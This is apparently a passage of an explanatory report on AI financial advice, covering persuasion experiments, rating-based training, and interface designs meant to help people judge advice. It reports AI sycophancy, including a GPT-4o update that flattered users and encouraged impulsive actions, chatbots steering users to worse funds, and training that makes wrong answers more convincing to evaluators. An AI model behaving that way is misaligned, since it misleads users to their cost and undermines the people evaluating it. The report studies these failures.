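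The second experiment tested whether the instruction to correct people was necessary. People whose chatbot tried to correct them moved about 49 points further from the misconception than people who did an unrelated task. Those whose chatbot only discussed it did not change significantly on average. But 27.6% of them became at least five points more convinced of the misconception, compared with 10.8% of those who did the unrelated task. Since the average hardly moved, others in the group must have become less convinced.

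The average shift of 49 points may be somewhat too high. Ross and colleagues excluded people for going off topic only in the group with the corrective chatbot, where 76% of participants remained, compared with at least 95% in the other groups. Even if the excluded people had not changed their minds at all, the average shift would still have been about 37 points.

It is unclear whether the participants could tell a good correction from a bad one. In the first experiment, people who knew less about finance found the chatbot more credible and changed their beliefs more. This helped them because the chatbot was right, but the researchers did not test a chatbot that argued for a misconception. GPT-4o might sometimes have done so without being instructed to. When the researchers repeatedly asked it whether it agreed with the misconceptions, it agreed with several on average.

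#### How far the results apply to newer models

The models in these studies are all weaker than the best available in late 2026, some by a wide margin. Takayanagi and colleagues used Llama-3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The correction experiments and part of *One Size Fits None* used GPT-4o, from the same year. The most recent models are GPT-5.5, in the donation experiment, and GPT-5.6 Terra, on which Choukhmane and colleagues reran their main simulations with similar results.

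Findings about the quality of advice can go out of date quickly. Niszczota and Abbas (2023), in *GPT has become financially literate*, gave OpenAI's models a 21-question test on which guessing would score 33%. GPT-3.5 scored about 65% and GPT-4 scored 99%. GPT-5.4 relied less on risk tolerance than GPT-4o did, which also suggests progress. A current model would probably misunderstand fewer investors than the small Llama model did, and it could easily imitate the style of a certified planner.

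Findings about users are likely to last longer, because improving a model doesn't make its users better at recognising mistakes. In the same 2023 study, participants calculated how much someone had to save each month to reach a goal. They could then revise their answer after seeing GPT-3.5's, and on average they moved 65% of the way towards it. Those who thought they knew little about finance moved 74% of the way, and the others moved 59%. Participants who expected the model to do better on the literacy test did not rely on it more.

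### What it costs to miss bad advice

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, 2026) ran an experiment similar to the problem of the saver with two index funds. The 3,700 participants (University of Bayreuth, *How AI Influences Financial Decisions*, 2026) decided how much to invest in each period and then chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index. Each fund charged a fixed commission on every purchase and took a percentage of the final balance.

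If a client invests *x* each period and pays a commission β on each purchase and a final percentage fee α, the final balance is proportional to (*x* − β)(1 − α). Which fund is better depends on *x* but not on how the index performs, because market growth multiplies both balances by the same factor. Suppose fund A charges $1 per purchase and 5% at the end, while fund B charges $5 and 1%. Before market growth, a client who invests $50 at a time keeps 49 × 0.95 = $46.55 of each payment with A and 45 × 0.99 = $44.55 with B, so A is better. For a client who invests $200 at a time, the figures are $189.05 and $193.05, so B is better.

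Participants chose between two funds, and some could ask a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to promote one of the funds, selected at random. Compared with no advice, the share of people choosing the better fund was 23.6 percentage points higher when the chatbot promoted that fund and 29.3 points lower when it promoted the worse one. The effects were about as large when participants learned that the chatbot came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice.

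These two numbers show how the cost of poor detection depends on the quality of the advice. If a chatbot promotes the better fund in a share *p* of cases, access to it changes the share of correct choices by

23.6*p* − 29.3(1 − *p*)

percentage points. The second term is the cost of missing bad advice, since clients who recognised every bad recommendation could ignore it and choose as well as they would have done alone.

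| Share of recommendations that are good | Points lost to bad recommendations | Overall change in correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.3 | +23 points |
| 95% | 1.5 | +21 points |
| 75% | 7 | +10 points |
| 50% | 15 | −3 points |
| 25% | 22 | −16 points |

The chatbot helps as long as it is right more than about 55% of the time. At 95% accuracy, even perfect detection of its mistakes would improve the result by only 1.5 points, and clients who rejected some good advice while trying to detect mistakes could easily lose more than that. At 25% accuracy, perfect detection would turn a large loss into a modest gain.

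The calculation assumes that clients respond the same way however good the adviser is. They might follow a chatbot with a good reputation more closely, which would make its occasional bad recommendations more harmful. The calculation also counts every wrong choice equally.

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) found a similar pattern outside finance. People judged whether contestants in a game show were lying, with advice from an AI system. A good system improved their accuracy whether or not they knew how good it was. A poor one made them less accurate than they were alone, but telling them its overall accuracy was enough to undo the harm, so they did not need to learn to spot individual mistakes. Clients of a financial chatbot rarely have such a figure for the kind of question they are asking.

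An adviser's accuracy matters more when the adviser is more persuasive. Greubel and colleagues also paid ordinary participants a commission to promote one of the funds in a chat. The chatbot with the bank's name on it raised correct choices by 9.9 points more than these human advisers did when promoting the better fund, and lowered them by 13.6 points more when promoting the worse one. Replacing such a person with an equally accurate chatbot would therefore help clients only if both were right more than about 58% of the time. Participants who worked as financial advisers were more persuasive than the ordinary participants but less persuasive than the chatbot.

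## What happens when clients' approval rewards the adviser

The calculations so far assume an adviser's accuracy is fixed, but advisers adapt to what their clients reward. A human adviser who pleases clients keeps them and gets referrals, and developers can train a chatbot on its users' ratings. If clients mostly reward things other than good advice, the advice can get worse while clients become more satisfied.

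Suppose an adviser has ten hours to prepare a financial plan. They spend *x* hours on polish (clear charts, a warm tone, a confident summary) and the other *y* hours on quality, such as comparing the fees of different funds. Both have diminishing returns, so the plan scores √(*x*/10) for polish and √(*y*/10) for quality. The client's rating is

*R* = (1 − *w*)√(*x*/10) + *w*√(*y*/10),

where *w* is the weight of quality in the rating. To get the highest rating, the adviser should spend

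*y* = 10*w*² / (*w*² + (1 − *w*)²)

hours on quality.

| Weight of quality in the rating (*w*) | Hours spent on quality | Polish | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 71% | 71% |
| 30% | 1.6 | 92% | 39% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 99% | 11% |

If quality counts for 10% of the client's rating, the adviser spends about seven of the ten hours' 600 minutes on it. Compared with an even split of the time, this raises the rating from 71% to 91% and cuts quality from 71% to 11%. This can happen even if the adviser sincerely believes that the plans clients like best are the best plans. Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because it only measures more precisely what clients like.

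Real ratings probably depend on the quality of the advice, but only weakly. In the 2003 Australian survey, the planners whom volunteers rated highly had written somewhat better plans. The effect of quality must also vary by topic, since most participants in the video experiments could judge advice on card debt, but only about a third could judge advice on fund fees. An adviser who wants high ratings therefore has a reason to get the advice right on topics most clients can judge, such as card debt, and to neglect topics such as fund fees.

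### Advisers who tell clients what they already believe

Agreeing with clients is an especially easy way to please them. Economists call it "catering" when advisers tell clients what they already believe in order to win their trust or business.

In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained auditors to American financial advisers to pose as clients with different investment portfolios. In some portfolios, the client had chased returns by buying whatever had recently done well, a mistake that benefits advisers financially. Others consisted of index funds with very low fees, or included shares in the client's employer, and these gave advisers less to gain.

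The advisers failed to correct their clients' mistakes and often reinforced those that were profitable for the advisers, such as chasing returns. But they also pushed clients who already had a cheap, well-diversified portfolio towards actively managed funds. Catering to clients' views can't explain that advice, but the funds' higher fees can. A saver who had correctly chosen the 0.05% index fund could easily have left such a meeting worse off.

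*Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2013), a study of Indian life insurance, separates the two motives better. It compares agents' recommendations for two products. Term insurance pays out only if the client dies within a set period. Whole life insurance also builds up savings, but it is so expensive that a term policy plus an ordinary savings account can provide over six times as much value. Agents earn far more commission on whole life.

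The researchers sent auditors with memorised scripts to insurance agents, and randomly varied the needs and beliefs the auditors expressed. Some said they wanted affordable cover for their families, which calls for term insurance. Others said they lacked the discipline to save on their own, which might justify whole life insurance. Each auditor also said they had heard that one of the two products might be good for them, and this product did not always match the needs they had described.

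When the client needed term insurance, 74% of agents recommended only whole life insurance, and just 5% recommended only term. One agent claimed that "term insurance is not for women".

The advice was generally bad, and clients' beliefs influenced it about as much as their needs did. Agents were 12 percentage points more likely to include term insurance in their recommendation if the client needed it, and 10 points more likely if the client had merely heard that it was good. They catered to a mistaken belief in term insurance even though correcting it would have earned them more commission. This would make sense if agents care about the chance of a sale as well as its value, since a client who is told they are wrong may leave without buying.

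Agents also catered to clients who favoured term insurance, without giving up much commission, by recommending it on top of whole life. When a client stated a belief in term insurance, agents were only 2 percentage points more likely to recommend it alone. In the published version of the study, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017) add that agents seemed to maximise the premiums clients paid. The earlier version's figures fit this. Among clients who both wanted affordable cover and had heard that term insurance was good, those steered to whole life would have paid about 28,000 rupees a year for 522,000 rupees of cover, while those recommended term would have paid about 31,000 rupees a year for 2.3 million. The premiums were similar despite the large difference in cover, so agents seem to have started from what the client could afford.

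Anagol and colleagues found no significant evidence that agents gave a client's belief less weight when it contradicted the client's stated need. If agents were reasonably treating the belief as a clue to what the client needed, they should have given it less weight in those cases.

*Money Doctors* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2015) presents a model in which better advisers don't draw clients away from the advisers they trust. Trust in a manager makes an investment feel less risky, so clients prefer a trusted manager to investing alone, even though managers on average do worse than the market after fees. Managers compete on fees, but trust keeps the fees above cost.

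If clients also have mistaken beliefs about which investments will do well, the managers pander to those beliefs. Betting against the clients' beliefs would bring better results in the long run, but Gennaioli and colleagues find that the profits from pandering discourage managers from doing so. Their model shows that pandering can survive among competing managers whose clients are free to leave, though it doesn't measure how common pandering is.

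### Clients who seem knowledgeable get better advice

An adviser tempted to recommend a poor product has to guess whether the client will refuse it. *Do Seemingly Smarter Consumers Get Better Advice?* (Bucher-Koenen and Koenen, 2015) presents a model based on this guess.

Suppose an adviser earns €100 for selling a poor pension contract and €40 for selling a good one, which every client would accept. The adviser expects 60% of clients who seem uninformed to accept the poor contract, but only 10% of those who seem knowledgeable. Offering the poor contract would then earn an average of €60 per client who seems uninformed and €10 per client who seems knowledgeable, compared with €40 for offering the good one. The adviser therefore offers the poor contract to clients who seem uninformed and the good one to the rest.

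If the two groups are equally large and the adviser can't tell them apart, 35% of all clients would accept the poor contract. The poor contract would then bring in €35 per client on average, less than the good one, so the adviser would offer everyone the good contract. Knowledgeable clients protect the others only as long as the adviser can't tell the two groups apart.

Refusals can protect clients too. If each refusal costs the adviser €60 in complaints or lost business, offering the poor contract to clients who seem uninformed earns the adviser an average of only €36 per client (60% of €100, minus 40% of €60). The adviser then does better to offer them the good contract.

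Bucher-Koenen and Koenen looked for this pattern in a survey of German households. They never saw the advice, so they inferred its quality from who followed it. They measured clients' knowledge with a four-question quiz. Advisers could not observe this knowledge, but they could observe a client's gender and might know whether the client had a degree, and both were related to quiz scores. 38% of men and 25% of women answered all four questions correctly.

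If advisers give worse advice to women, women who know enough to notice should follow it less than other women do. Knowledge should matter less among men, who would be getting good advice. The 660 people who talked to professional advisers rated how closely they followed the advice, from 0 to 10. Each additional correct quiz answer lowered this rating by 0.25 points among women and 0.09 among men, and by 0.19 points among people without a degree and 0.01 among graduates. The effects were statistically significant only for women and for people without a degree, and the researchers conclude that these groups receive worse advice.

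The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests, because the test depends on the difference between the groups, and chance could easily produce the differences found. The published standard errors imply a standard error of about 0.14 for the gap of 0.16 between women and men, and about 0.17 for the gap of 0.18 by education.

The survey's questions about state-subsidised private pensions measure the advice more directly. In a sample of 36 of these contracts, costs varied by almost 20 percentage points, so offers were worth comparing. Among contract owners who had consulted an adviser, 39% of the men and 22% of the women had received at least two written offers. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may partly reflect how many offers clients asked for. The figures also include offers that a partner had received.

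Anagol and colleagues tested the idea in an experiment with auditors who posed as clients. All the auditors in this part of the study said they wanted as much cover as possible and did not want to use insurance as an investment. Some added that they had shopped around and knew the types of policy, while others said they didn't understand life insurance very well. Agents were 10 percentage points more likely to include term insurance in their recommendation to the auditors who seemed knowledgeable, but the result was significant only at the 10% level. Agents were no more likely to recommend term insurance alone to these auditors.

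None of these results is very convincing by itself, but they support the same conclusion, and the model is a plausible explanation for them. If the model is right, the clients who are worst at noticing bad advice also receive more of it. In the pension example, 60% of the clients who seem uninformed end up with the poor contract, and none of the others do.

A chatbot that earns no commission gains nothing by giving better advice to clients who seem clever. Those clients can still get better advice, as they did in the simulations by Choukhmane and colleagues, but presumably only because they ask better questions.

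### How users' ratings train a chatbot

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company turns ratings into changes in a model:

1. Developers first train the model on examples of ideal responses, which people or existing models have written.
2. They then give the model a prompt and have it write responses.
3. They score the responses using several "reward signals", which can include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.
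4. They adjust the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

Developers repeat the last three steps over many prompts, a method called reinforcement learning. The signals' relative weights shape the model's behaviour, much as *w* shaped the adviser's.

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

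The update had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback probably amplified the problem, because it can favour agreeable answers. We can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings alone, because the update also made other changes, including to how the model used its memory of past conversations.

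OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it, and the standard evaluations looked good. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

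The earlier worked example shows how a change in weights can produce this combination of results. Suppose a developer trains a model on a mixture of users' ratings, in which quality has a weight of 10%, and experts' grades, which depend only on quality. With equal weights on the two signals, quality has a total weight of 55%, and the best mix of effort gives a quality of 77%. Now suppose a new user signal cuts the experts' share to 20%. Quality falls to 36%, but the average user rating rises from 65% to 88%. An A/B test based on those ratings would clearly favour the worse model. (OpenAI has not published its actual weights, so these numbers are only illustrative.)

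The company noticed its mistake within days, partly from users' feedback, so users' approval does not always hide a problem. But flattery is relatively easy to notice. If an update had instead made the model slightly more likely to recommend expensive index funds, few users would have noticed a reason to complain.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people enjoy at first and then tire of. It would do much less for the saver with the expensive fund, who may be satisfied for thirty years.

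Training on ratings can also make the ratings less reliable. Researchers have found that it can make a model's wrong answers more convincing to the people who evaluate them. The worked example holds the weight of quality in the ratings fixed as the adviser adapts. If the adviser also gets better at making bad advice look good, that weight falls, and later ratings become even less useful for training.

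### How often chatbots agree with their users

Maier and colleagues also measured sycophancy in their donation experiment, in which people discussed how to split a prize between themselves and a charity. GPT-5.5 explicitly or implicitly affirmed the user's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Outright challenges were rare, at 0% for GPT-5.5 and 3% for the humans.

The comparison is somewhat uneven because the chatbot wrote far more and so had more opportunities to affirm something. But it is fairer than the comparison in an earlier study by Cheng and colleagues (2026), which also found more sycophancy in language models than in people. Maier and colleagues point out that most of the human answers in that study came from Reddit, an online forum where people are expected to argue.

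Participants noticed the agreement, rating the chatbot as more aligned with their initial opinion and more reassuring about it. But the more an adviser seemed to agree with them, the less manipulative they thought it was (the correlation was about −0.4 for both the chatbot and the humans). Someone who takes agreement as a sign of honesty will have trouble recognising catering.

Agreeing with a client can be good advice, but it does harm when the client's plan is a mistake. In experiments by Ross, So and Lo on financial misconceptions, GPT-4o did little by default to correct its clients' mistakes, much like the American advisers. It corrected them effectively when instructed to, so it did not lack the ability.

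### Other pressures on advisers

Instead of relying on users' approval, developers can pay experts to grade answers, train models to follow written principles, and use tasks whose answers a computer can check. Fund fees suit the last method because a program can look up whether the recommended fund is the cheapest one tracking its index. It is harder for a program to check how much risk a family should take, so developers would need experts or principles for that.

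These alternatives help only if developers give them enough weight. When OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, its written principles, the Model Spec, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and some of its expert testers had doubts about the update. OpenAI gave more weight to favourable reactions from users. It later said it would add tests for sycophancy, and that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when A/B tests look good. That seems like the right response, but it will work only if the company sticks to it when a popular update is ready.

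Reputation and competition could also discipline advisers. To test this, Anagol and colleagues had some auditors say they had heard about a product from another agent they were thinking of buying from, while others said they had heard about it from a friend. Overall, mentioning a rival agent made no important difference to whether agents included term insurance in their recommendations. But when clients needed term insurance and believed in whole life, mentioning a rival made agents about 10 percentage points more likely to include term insurance. An agent could impress these clients by telling them something the rival had not. However, this was one of several groups the researchers examined, and even in this group agents did not switch to recommending term insurance alone.

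Competition between companies can make uninformed clients worse off. In another model by Anagol and colleagues, informed clients buy the cheapest insurance, while uninformed ones buy whatever an agent persuades them to buy. Suppose cover costs an insurer 4 to provide and nobody would pay more than 10. A monopolist would charge informed clients 7 and uninformed clients 8. If two insurers compete moderately for the same clients, the price for informed clients falls to 4 because they compare prices. The price for uninformed clients rises to 8.5 because insurers pay agents higher commissions to win these clients.

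Schoar, who worked on the American audit study, also said in a statement to Congress that when many clients are poorly informed, honest advisers may struggle to compete with rivals who attract clients with exaggerated claims.

Competition may work better for chatbots than for human advisers. Each human adviser has to be examined separately, whereas a single chatbot advises millions of people, so even an expensive expert test would cost little per client. Clients could then choose by the published results without judging any advice themselves. The test would have to use questions like those that ordinary clients write, since the advice depends on the wording, and clients would have to care about the results. The participants who preferred the extroverted chatbot had no such test to consult and chose the one they enjoyed talking to. A developer competing for users like them has good reason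 to make its chatbot more charming.

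## Explanations, warnings and other changes to the interface

Clients might judge advice better if the screen showed them more than a recommendation. An interface can explain the software's reasoning, show how uncertain the software is, link to sources, make clients give their own answer before they see the advice, or warn them about scams. These changes could lead clients to reject more bad advice, but a fair test also has to measure how much good advice they reject.

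### Explaining a credit decision

Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, ran such a test for the FCA with 8,860 UK adults. Participants imagined that they had applied for a credit card, and judged five decisions that an algorithm had helped to make. The researchers warned them that the algorithm could make mistakes and paid them for every correct judgment. Along with the applicant's profile, each participant saw one of four explanations:

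- a full data list, with all six pieces of data available to the algorithm, where each came from, and the average for past applicants
- a factor list, with only the data the algorithm had used, how important each item was, and whether it helped or hurt the application
- a detailed factor list, which added the sources and averages to the factor list
- the detailed factor list plus the exact rule that the algorithm had applied

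Two of the decisions were correct and three were wrongful rejections. In one wrongful rejection, the algorithm had received wrong data: a debt collection account that the applicant had never had. In the other two, the data were right but the logic was flawed. One applicant earned £180,000 and used little of their available credit, but the algorithm considered only debt collection accounts. The other earned £280,000, but the algorithm ignored this income.

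The table shows what percentage of participants judged each decision correctly.

| Decision | Full data list | Factor list | Detailed factor list | Detailed list plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 96% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Correct rejection | 94% | 95% | 93% | 93% |
| Wrong input data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Reliance on one factor | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Relevant factor ignored | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
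| Average | 82% | 79% | 79% | 75% |

Showing people more of the algorithm's logic made them worse at noticing flaws in that logic. All four groups judged the correct decisions about equally well, so people did not just become more trusting in general. With the correct rejection as the good advice, *d′*, which measures how well people separate good advice from bad, was about 1.6 for the ignored income when people saw the full data list and about 1.0 when they saw the detailed list plus the rule.

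People shown the full data list were 1 to 3 percentage points less likely to challenge the decision based on a wrong input. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reports that, among people with the full list who challenged it, 69% picked the right reason, compared with 78% to 80% in the other groups. So about 63% of people with the full list both challenged the decision and knew why, against about 74% of the others, which is a wider gap. This matters because the lender told applicants that it would reconsider only if they gave a valid reason.

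For the ignored income, the full list did better on this measure too. About 31% of people given the full list challenged the decision for the right reason, compared with 14% to 16% in the other groups.

Belton and colleagues suggest that wrong entries were probably easier to find because the factor lists were shorter, often with only one or two rows instead of six. They also suggest that people who can see how the algorithm decided may miss flawed logic because they check whether the algorithm followed its own logic and forget to ask whether that logic makes sense. They call both explanations speculative, but the effect of the rule supports the second. Adding the rule cut detection by 12 points for the reliance on one factor and by 5 points for the ignored income, even though the rows of the table stayed the same.

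The full list may also have helped in a simpler way, by putting the ignored £280,000 next to the average income of past applicants. People with a factor list had to notice the figure in the profile. A robo-adviser could make the same kind of omission by explaining, truthfully, that the expensive index fund tracks a broad index and suits a thirty-year horizon. The saver would then have no reason to think about fees.

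People preferred the explanations that helped them less. Of the people shown the full data list, 62% said they had enough information and 72% felt confident about challenging a wrong decision. In the other groups, 74% to 78% said they had enough information and 76% to 78% felt confident. A lender that used a customer survey to choose its explanation would therefore pick one of the less helpful ones.

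The experiment has several limits. Three of the four rejections were wrong, so a participant who challenged every rejection without reading anything would have scored 80%, more than the average in three of the four groups. Wrong rejections are presumably rarer in practice. The researchers counted a decision as wrong if it disagreed with their simplified prediction of who would miss a payment, but some participants may have had sensible reasons to reject a high earner with unpaid debts. Every group received an explanation, so we can't tell whether any explanation was better than none. The researchers compared participants by age and sex but not by financial literacy.

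### When checking is worth the effort

An explanation is useful for oversight only if the client checks it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people decide whether to check by weighing the effort against the benefit. It suggests that explanations did not help in many earlier experiments because checking them was about as much work as doing the task. In one of those experiments, people judged the nutritional content of a meal from a photo, and the AI's explanation listed estimates for each ingredient, which took as long to assess as the meal itself.

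In one study, 731 people worked with a simulated AI that suggested the exit from a maze. In easy mazes, people accepted wrong suggestions equally often with and without an explanation. In harder mazes, where finding the exit without help took much more effort, people with an explanation accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced these mistakes further, and so did higher pay for correct answers. People probably detected the errors and didn't just become more suspicious of the AI, because checking a route through a maze shows whether it works.

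The argument can be written as a simple condition. If a share *b* of recommendations are bad, following a bad one costs *L*, and a reliable check costs *c* in time and effort, checking is worthwhile when

*bL* > *c*.

The expensive index fund costs the saver about $1,300 in today's money. If one recommendation in 20 is as bad as that, checking a recommendation is worth up to $65. Few people would read two fund prospectuses for $65, but nearly anyone could read a line comparing the fund's fee with the fee of the cheapest fund tracking the same index. Three paragraphs on the merits of index funds would not make the recommendation easier to check. The fee comparison would have to come from a source the saver can trust, because an adviser that recommends the wrong fund could also compare it with the wrong alternatives.

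Checking a portfolio also takes more knowledge than checking a route through a maze, because everybody knows what an exit looks like. An explanation can make checking easier only for clients who know what to check, so clients with low financial literacy may gain less.

### Links to sources

Sources give clients something to check outside the adviser's own text. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested sources with 308 American adults. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. Theta's answers, half of which were wrong, came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. Participants could open the links but were told not to search the web themselves.

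The *d′* values in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 33% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 17% | 22% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 32% | 27% | 0.15 |
| Both | 23% | 20% | 0.10 |

The first value is negative because the researchers deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers looked more plausible than its right ones.

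Explanations mainly made people more trusting, since they rejected fewer answers, both right and wrong. Sources led people to reject more wrong answers and fewer right ones. But even then, judging the answers was only slightly better than deferring to Theta. With sources alone, participants got about 53% of the questions right, compared with 50% for someone who always agreed with Theta. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had rejected its right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study, they would have scored 69%, compared with 90% for someone who always agreed.

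The effect was modest partly because 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but opened none. Some of this gap may exist because careful people click more. Even 37% is rather discouraging, because the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

Links can reassure people who don't open them. When answers had no explanations, adding sources raised participants' confidence from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7 on questions where Theta was wrong. Real chatbots sometimes cite pages that don't support their claims. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can increase trust even when they only weakly support the claim.

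### Visible contradictions

Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations happened to contradict themselves. In the Brazil example, the answer was "yes", but the explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million, roughly half the continent's total of about 430 million. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent.

The contradictory explanations belonged to three particular questions, so the comparison was not random. None of the right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether people would also have rejected right answers that did. Still, a contradiction is one of the few warning signs that a client can notice without knowing the subject. Kim and colleagues propose software that finds and highlights contradictions.

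Highlighting contradictions seems worthwhile, since 70% of participants accepted an answer that the arithmetic beside it disproved. But clients lose this warning once developers fix the contradictions, as they do when developers fix mistakes in simple sums.

### Displayed uncertainty

A chatbot could instead show clients when its advice is likely to be wrong. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three ways of doing this. The study gave 192 Americans eight difficult medical questions, with four right and four wrong answers from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. One group saw a bar with a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the reasoning, with a score for each step. A third saw the words with higher uncertainty highlighted in red. The fourth saw no information about uncertainty. Everyone could open links and search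 the web.

None of the displays made people's final answers more accurate. Marking words in red was meant to make people cautious, but it raised their agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. They accepted more of the right answers (89%, up from 83%) and more of the wrong ones (57%, up from 52%), perhaps because they took unmarked words as verified.

The diagram reduced checking but did not change agreement. People opened a link on 32% of questions, down from 56%, and searched the web on 25%, down from 34%. One participant explained that the AI tool had already summarised all the key information. Both the single score and the diagram made people less confident in their own answers without improving those answers.

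The scores were part of the problem. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used common methods of estimating uncertainty, which often give high confidence to wrong answers. Better scores might help more, but a chatbot's general record on finance would not be enough, because the saver needs a score that is lower for the expensive fund than for the cheap one. If a chatbot displays 90% for both, the saver can't use the score to choose between them, even if 90% is the chatbot's true average accuracy.

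The researchers also cite an earlier experiment on wording, in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while an impersonal statement of uncertainty worked less well. Training chatbots on users' ratings may remove such phrases, however. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cites research showing that people read plain statements as confident, and that raters often prefer confident answers whether or not they are correct.

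All the participants in the medical experiment had a degree and had used language models before. If they didn't benefit from the uncertainty displays, there is little reason to expect that less educated clients would.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Another approach is to make people think before they can accept the advice. Designs that do this are called "cognitive forcing functions". The idea comes from aviation and medicine, and a doctor, for example, might have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) applied it to AI advice. Some of its interfaces made people wait for the AI's suggestion or commit to their own answer first.

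The 199 participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from photos of meals and choose a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave suggestions with explanations, but it picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. When the AI was wrong, people using an ordinary interface chose its ingredient 64% of the time and the right one 8% of the time. With the forcing designs, these figures were 48% and 27%.

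Yet overall, people did no better at finding the right ingredient, succeeding 57% of the time with the forcing designs and 56% without them. Since the AI was right three quarters of the time, these averages imply that people's success rate when its suggestion was correct fell from about 72% to about 67%. People caught more of the AI's mistakes but also rejected more of its good suggestions, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, the forcing designs would have made results worse.

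People who saw no AI suggestions found the right ingredient on 49% of the questions that the AI got wrong, compared with 27% for people using the forcing designs. Participants evidently knew enough to answer many of these questions, but wrong advice misled them even when they had to think first. A saver who has no idea which index fund is better could only guess if asked to commit to an answer, and a guess is a poor basis for rejecting the adviser's answer. In the video experiments, only about a third of participants found the fee advice clear, so a commitment step on fees could help at most that third.

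Buçinca and colleagues also compared people by how much they enjoy mental effort, a trait psychologists call "need for cognition". This trait probably affects who checks advice, though it isn't the same as financial literacy. Both groups got better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, people who enjoy mental effort improved from 2% to 11%, while the others went from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance.

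Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 people on predicting violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, especially among people who dislike mental effort. Most tests of forcing designs have used single decisions, and *AI Watchdog* found none that tested them as a defence against manipulation over a long chat.

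Users may not tolerate these designs. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often find the most effective ones frustrating. In the 2021 experiment, people who trusted and liked the system more did worse when it was wrong.

### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people, an AI system, and the two together performed the same task. On average, the human-AI pairs did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two working alone. In over 95% of the pairs, a human made the final decision.

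Results depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When people were better, human-AI pairs outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations on average. When the AI was better, pairs did worse than the AI alone by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one research team that used the same interface for different tasks. In classifying photos of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%.

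This is probably because people who know a task well can also tell when to overrule the AI. The saver's case is closer to the hotel reviews, where letting people overrule the AI gave results 4 points worse than deferring to it. As AI systems improve, more tasks will be like the hotel reviews. The systems in the analysis are far weaker than current ones, so these experiments probably include more tasks where people outperformed the AI than a new set would.

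Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to how well pairs performed. This suggests that adding either is not a reliable way to make a pair better than its stronger member. They may still help in some cases, because an average over many designs can hide good and bad ones, and the FCA's explanations had opposite effects on different errors.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest dividing the work instead, so that each partner does only what it does better. A saver could check the facts about their own life, such as when they will need the money, and leave the choice of fund to the software. Only three of the 106 experiments tried a division fixed in advance. In those three, the pair did slightly better on average than the stronger partner alone, but with so few experiments the difference could easily be due to chance.

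### Warnings and flags against scams

Scams are easier to recognise than poor advice because many share features such as promises of guaranteed returns and pressure to act quickly. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investor Scams* (2024) reports an experiment for the Ontario Securities Commission with 2,010 Canadian adults. Each had a simulated $10,000 to divide among six investments on a social media feed, three legitimate and three fraudulent. Participants' payment depended partly on how their investments performed.

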